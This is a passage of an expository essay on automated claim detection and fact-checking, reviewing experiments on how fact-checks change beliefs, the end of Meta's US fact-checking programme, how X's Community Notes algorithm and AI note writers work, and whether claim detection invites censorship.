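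A newsroom could test this by showing its staff the ranked list on randomly chosen mornings and hiding it on the others. People who did not know which mornings had the list would then grade every claim the staff chose for potential harm, perhaps using Cunliffe-Jones's harm model. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for this premise rests mainly on the volume of material. Nobody can read everything the software takes in, and a list that is somewhat better than chance will lead staff to some claims they would never have seen.

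### What a check does to beliefs

Researchers have tested the effect of fact-checks on beliefs much more thoroughly. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to see a false claim alone, the claim followed by a fact-check, or, in the control group, neither. Everyone then rated their belief in the claim on a five-point scale.

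The fact-checks lowered belief by 0.59 points on average, about 15% of the scale's range, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claim on its own raised belief by less than 0.07 points. This suggests that a single exposure to a false claim has little effect, which fits Budak and colleagues' view better than Ecker's. Repetition by trusted politicians may have a larger effect.

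A meta-analysis by Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 studies with about 21,000 participants. The average effect on political beliefs was 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who read a fact-check held a more accurate belief than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was weaker when the fact-check rated truth on a scale, when it refuted only part of a claim and when the claim came from an election campaign. Many claims that detectors find in political debates have these features, so fact-checkers should expect a smaller effect there.

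Other experiments found less durable effects. Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, studied people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Fact-checks made false beliefs about Covid less common, especially among the people most prone to them, but the improvement did not last, even when participants saw checks repeatedly. Both results could be right if durability depends on the subject. People heard about Covid every day, and later information could displace what they had read in a check.

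In all these experiments, the researchers showed participants the check, but outside the laboratory most people who hear a false claim never see the correction. On Porter and Wood's averages, about 12% of those who heard a claim would have to read the check to cancel the rise in belief that the claim caused (0.07 ÷ 0.59). This assumes that one exposure is typical and that the people who read checks are as open to persuasion as everyone else. Heavy consumers of false stories are probably less open to it. A good check of a well-chosen claim therefore achieves little unless somebody distributes it.

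Checks written by AI have had mixed effects. In the 2024 *PNAS* experiment, an LLM's judgements of headlines did not help readers on average, but checks written by people did. The LLM also raised belief in false headlines when it was unsure about them, and participants who chose to see its judgements were more likely to believe false headlines. The model was an early version of ChatGPT that was often unsure about true headlines, so a current model with web search would probably make fewer such mistakes. The result still shows that uncertain verdicts can do harm, as well as wrong ones.

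AI did much better in conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), over 2,000 Americans explained a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Unlike people scrolling past a post, the participants had agreed to a conversation.

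Li and Bakker's more recent test took place on a real platform, but it measured how raters judged notes, not what they believed afterwards. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The gap was nearly the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54% of the rest. AI notes are evidently at least as acceptable as the notes volunteers write, though that is a lower standard than a professional fact-check.

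### Who acts on a check

Full Fact secured about one correction for every nine checks it published in 2025, and the politician or newspaper concerned had to agree to each correction. Social media platforms can act without a speaker's consent and on a much larger scale, so whether finding claims helps to control misinformation depends heavily on what the platforms do.

From 2016, Meta paid outside fact-checkers to rate posts, labelled the ones they rated false and showed them to fewer people. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the programme would end in the United States, calling fact-checkers "too politically biased". Watt and Riedlinger report that other platforms also withdrew support. Meta's American users can now propose Community Notes.

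The programme had a large gap even before it ended. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) note in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* that Meta's rules prohibit its partners from checking political speech. A claim like the British minister's about economic growth, which a claim detector finds easily, was therefore among those Meta was least likely to act on.

#### What European fact-checkers know about their effect

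Meta has kept its fact-checking partnerships in the European Union, where it reports working with 29 organisations in 23 languages. Platforms that signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which became a formal code of conduct in 2025, promised to cooperate with fact-checkers, use their work and give them data. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared the platforms' reports with a February 2025 survey of 41 experts in 21 EU countries.

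The experts assessed 50 agreements with platforms. Of these, 36 covered Meta's Facebook or Instagram, six Google's services, four Microsoft's Bing and four TikTok. They mostly rated their experience with Meta and Google good or fair, and with TikTok poor. Their most common complaint was that they seldom learn whether a check led to a label or lowered a post's visibility. One respondent said that the only data on impact came from the platforms' own reports and that "we can't verify that it is accurate". The survey was small and by invitation, and it does not represent every fact-checker in Europe. But Botan also found this information missing from the platforms' reports.

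Nobody outside the platforms can tell how often fact-checks reduce a claim's spread in the EU. Without knowing which checks worked, fact-checkers cannot use past results to choose their next claims, and developers cannot train ranking software on them. The platforms' commitment may also be weakening. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a report by the European fact-checkers' network, found that some companies were officially abandoning commitments they had long ignored while still presenting themselves as signatories.

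#### How Community Notes decide what to show

Community Notes replace the professional's verdict with agreement between raters who usually disagree. The program estimates each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall average, i(rater) measures how generous the rater is, and i(note) measures how helpful the note is to people of all views. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale that, in practice, runs roughly from left to right. Suppose μ and i(rater) add up to 0.3 for both a left-wing rater with f = −1 and a right-wing rater with f = +1. If both rate a note 1, their ratings fit i(note) = 0.7 and f(note) = 0. If the right-wing rater rates it 1 and the left-wing rater rates it 0, i(note) is 0.2 and f(note) is 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.

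X shows a note if i(note) exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the note that both sides like would appear and the partisan one would not. The program also pulls i(note) towards zero, so even a popular note appears only after it has enough ratings to overcome this pull.

Published Community Notes are usually accurate. Medical professionals who judged 205 notes about Covid found 97% of them accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The same review cites evidence that raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take effort to research, and that the system may do worse on polarising subjects. That would be a serious weakness against political disinformation, which is often designed to divide people.

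#### Speed, coverage and spread

Notes reduce the spread of a post once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another in which notes reduced spread by 62% on average. But according to studies reviewed in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened, and 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

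These figures give a rough estimate of the total effect. If a note cuts the last 20% of a post's engagement by 46 to 62%, it prevents about 9 to 12% of the total. If only 9% of posts with a proposed note ever show one, and those posts are typical, notes prevent about 1% of engagement with all posts with a proposed note. The real figure is probably higher because raters pay more attention to popular posts, but it is still consistent with studies of the programme's introduction, which found little reduction in overall engagement with misinformation.

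AI Note Writers have improved coverage more clearly than speed. The number of notes that X shows each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a visible note in June 2026, 42% had no human proposal, and 30% had no AI proposal. X's own AI writer was the first to propose a lasting note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. But faster drafting did not remove the wait for raters, who took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on an AI note and 6.3 hours on a human one in R Street's data.

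Two studies seem to disagree about how often AI notes succeed:

| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | What they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes by all writers over seven months |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer and human writers on the same set of posts |

R Street's AI writers worked on posts that users had already flagged, while human writers could choose any post, including many cryptocurrency scams that few raters looked at. This probably makes the AI look better by comparison. Li and Bakker compare AI and human notes on the same posts, but 66% of the human notes came first and gathered more ratings. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have qualified, a difference too small to be conclusive. The AI notes got slightly higher helpfulness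 scores. The fairest conclusion is that AI writers match volunteers and can work on many more posts.

Very few people control the output of Community Notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, up from about 10% the previous autumn. Volunteers had never shared the work equally. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* found that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024. But X's own team now runs the largest AI writer, so the platform's owner also decides which posts about half of the visible notes address. Human raters can reject those notes, but they cannot rate notes that the program never proposed.

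#### Professional fact-checkers on the replacement

Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations work in 41 countries (*Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 2026). One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The interviewees thought volunteers could deal with simple cases, such as an old photograph presented as new, and some used notes to see which claims were gaining attention. But they complained that notes appear too slowly, depend on unpaid work and come from people whose methods and motives nobody can inspect, and one fact-checker in Southeast Asia rarely saw any notes.

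The fact-checkers expected AI Note Writers to bring speed and scale, but also invented sources and misunderstandings of local politics. Most of them were making predictions, because they gave their views before X had admitted its first AI writer. Later evidence on sources is more favourable, since raters marked AI notes as citing good sources more often than human notes. Fact-checkers also have an interest in not being replaced, but their claim that professional fact-checking and Community Notes depend on each other has independent support. AI writers often cite Reuters, Snopes and AFP's fact-checks, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* also finds that notes frequently rely on professional work. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers and relies on notes weakens one of the notes' main sources.

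Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort posts by difficulty and risk, volunteers annotate the simple ones, and professionals investigate the rest. Claim-ranking software would then have a clear use on the platforms themselves. This is still a proposal, and it needs a platform willing to pay for the professionals.

### Whether finding claims at scale invites censorship

A program that can find everyone who makes a certain claim is as useful to a censor as to a fact-checker. Governments have used laws against misinformation to arrest or imprison more than 120 journalists since 2016, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures cited in *Misinformed about misinformation*. Claim detection would make such laws easier to enforce. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, published by the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that free expression is the best way to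 find the truth and that people should counter bad speech with good speech.

Fact-checkers reply that choosing a claim to check is different from removing it. When Full Fact checked the growth claim, the minister's interview stayed available, and Hansard changed only because another minister's office agreed to correct it. A published check is the kind of counter-speech that Cato recommends. Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* calls the charge of censorship disingenuous, but that is too sweeping, because some governments do use the fight against misinformation to silence people, as the arrests of journalists show.

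Fact-checking is easier to defend against complaints of censorship when it only adds information than when a verdict has automatic consequences. Under Meta's programme, a "false" rating made a post less visible. The fact-checkers removed nothing themselves, but they did not know how large the reduction was or how many people it prevented from seeing the post. Community Notes are easier to defend because the post stays up and readers who see the note decide for themselves whether to share it, but complaints of bias have continued. Research cited by Bozkurt and colleagues found that raters on X flag Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats', but the count alone cannot show whether the raters are biased or Republicans post more misinformation.

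The greatest risk comes from acting on claims without checking them. Many claims that deserve a check turn out to be true, so a platform that demoted every post with a high check-worthiness score would hide accurate claims along with false ones. In *The Fragmentation of Truth*, Bélair-Gagnon (2026) argues that platforms are already moving in this direction, because they use AI to suppress borderline material during elections and put legal and commercial risk ahead of accuracy.

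Platforms could prevent this by leaving a post's visibility unchanged until a named organisation has published a verdict with its evidence, and by letting the author appeal. Fact-checking organisations could license their software on the condition that nobody uses its scores to restrict posts. Neither rule would bind a government that built its own detector.
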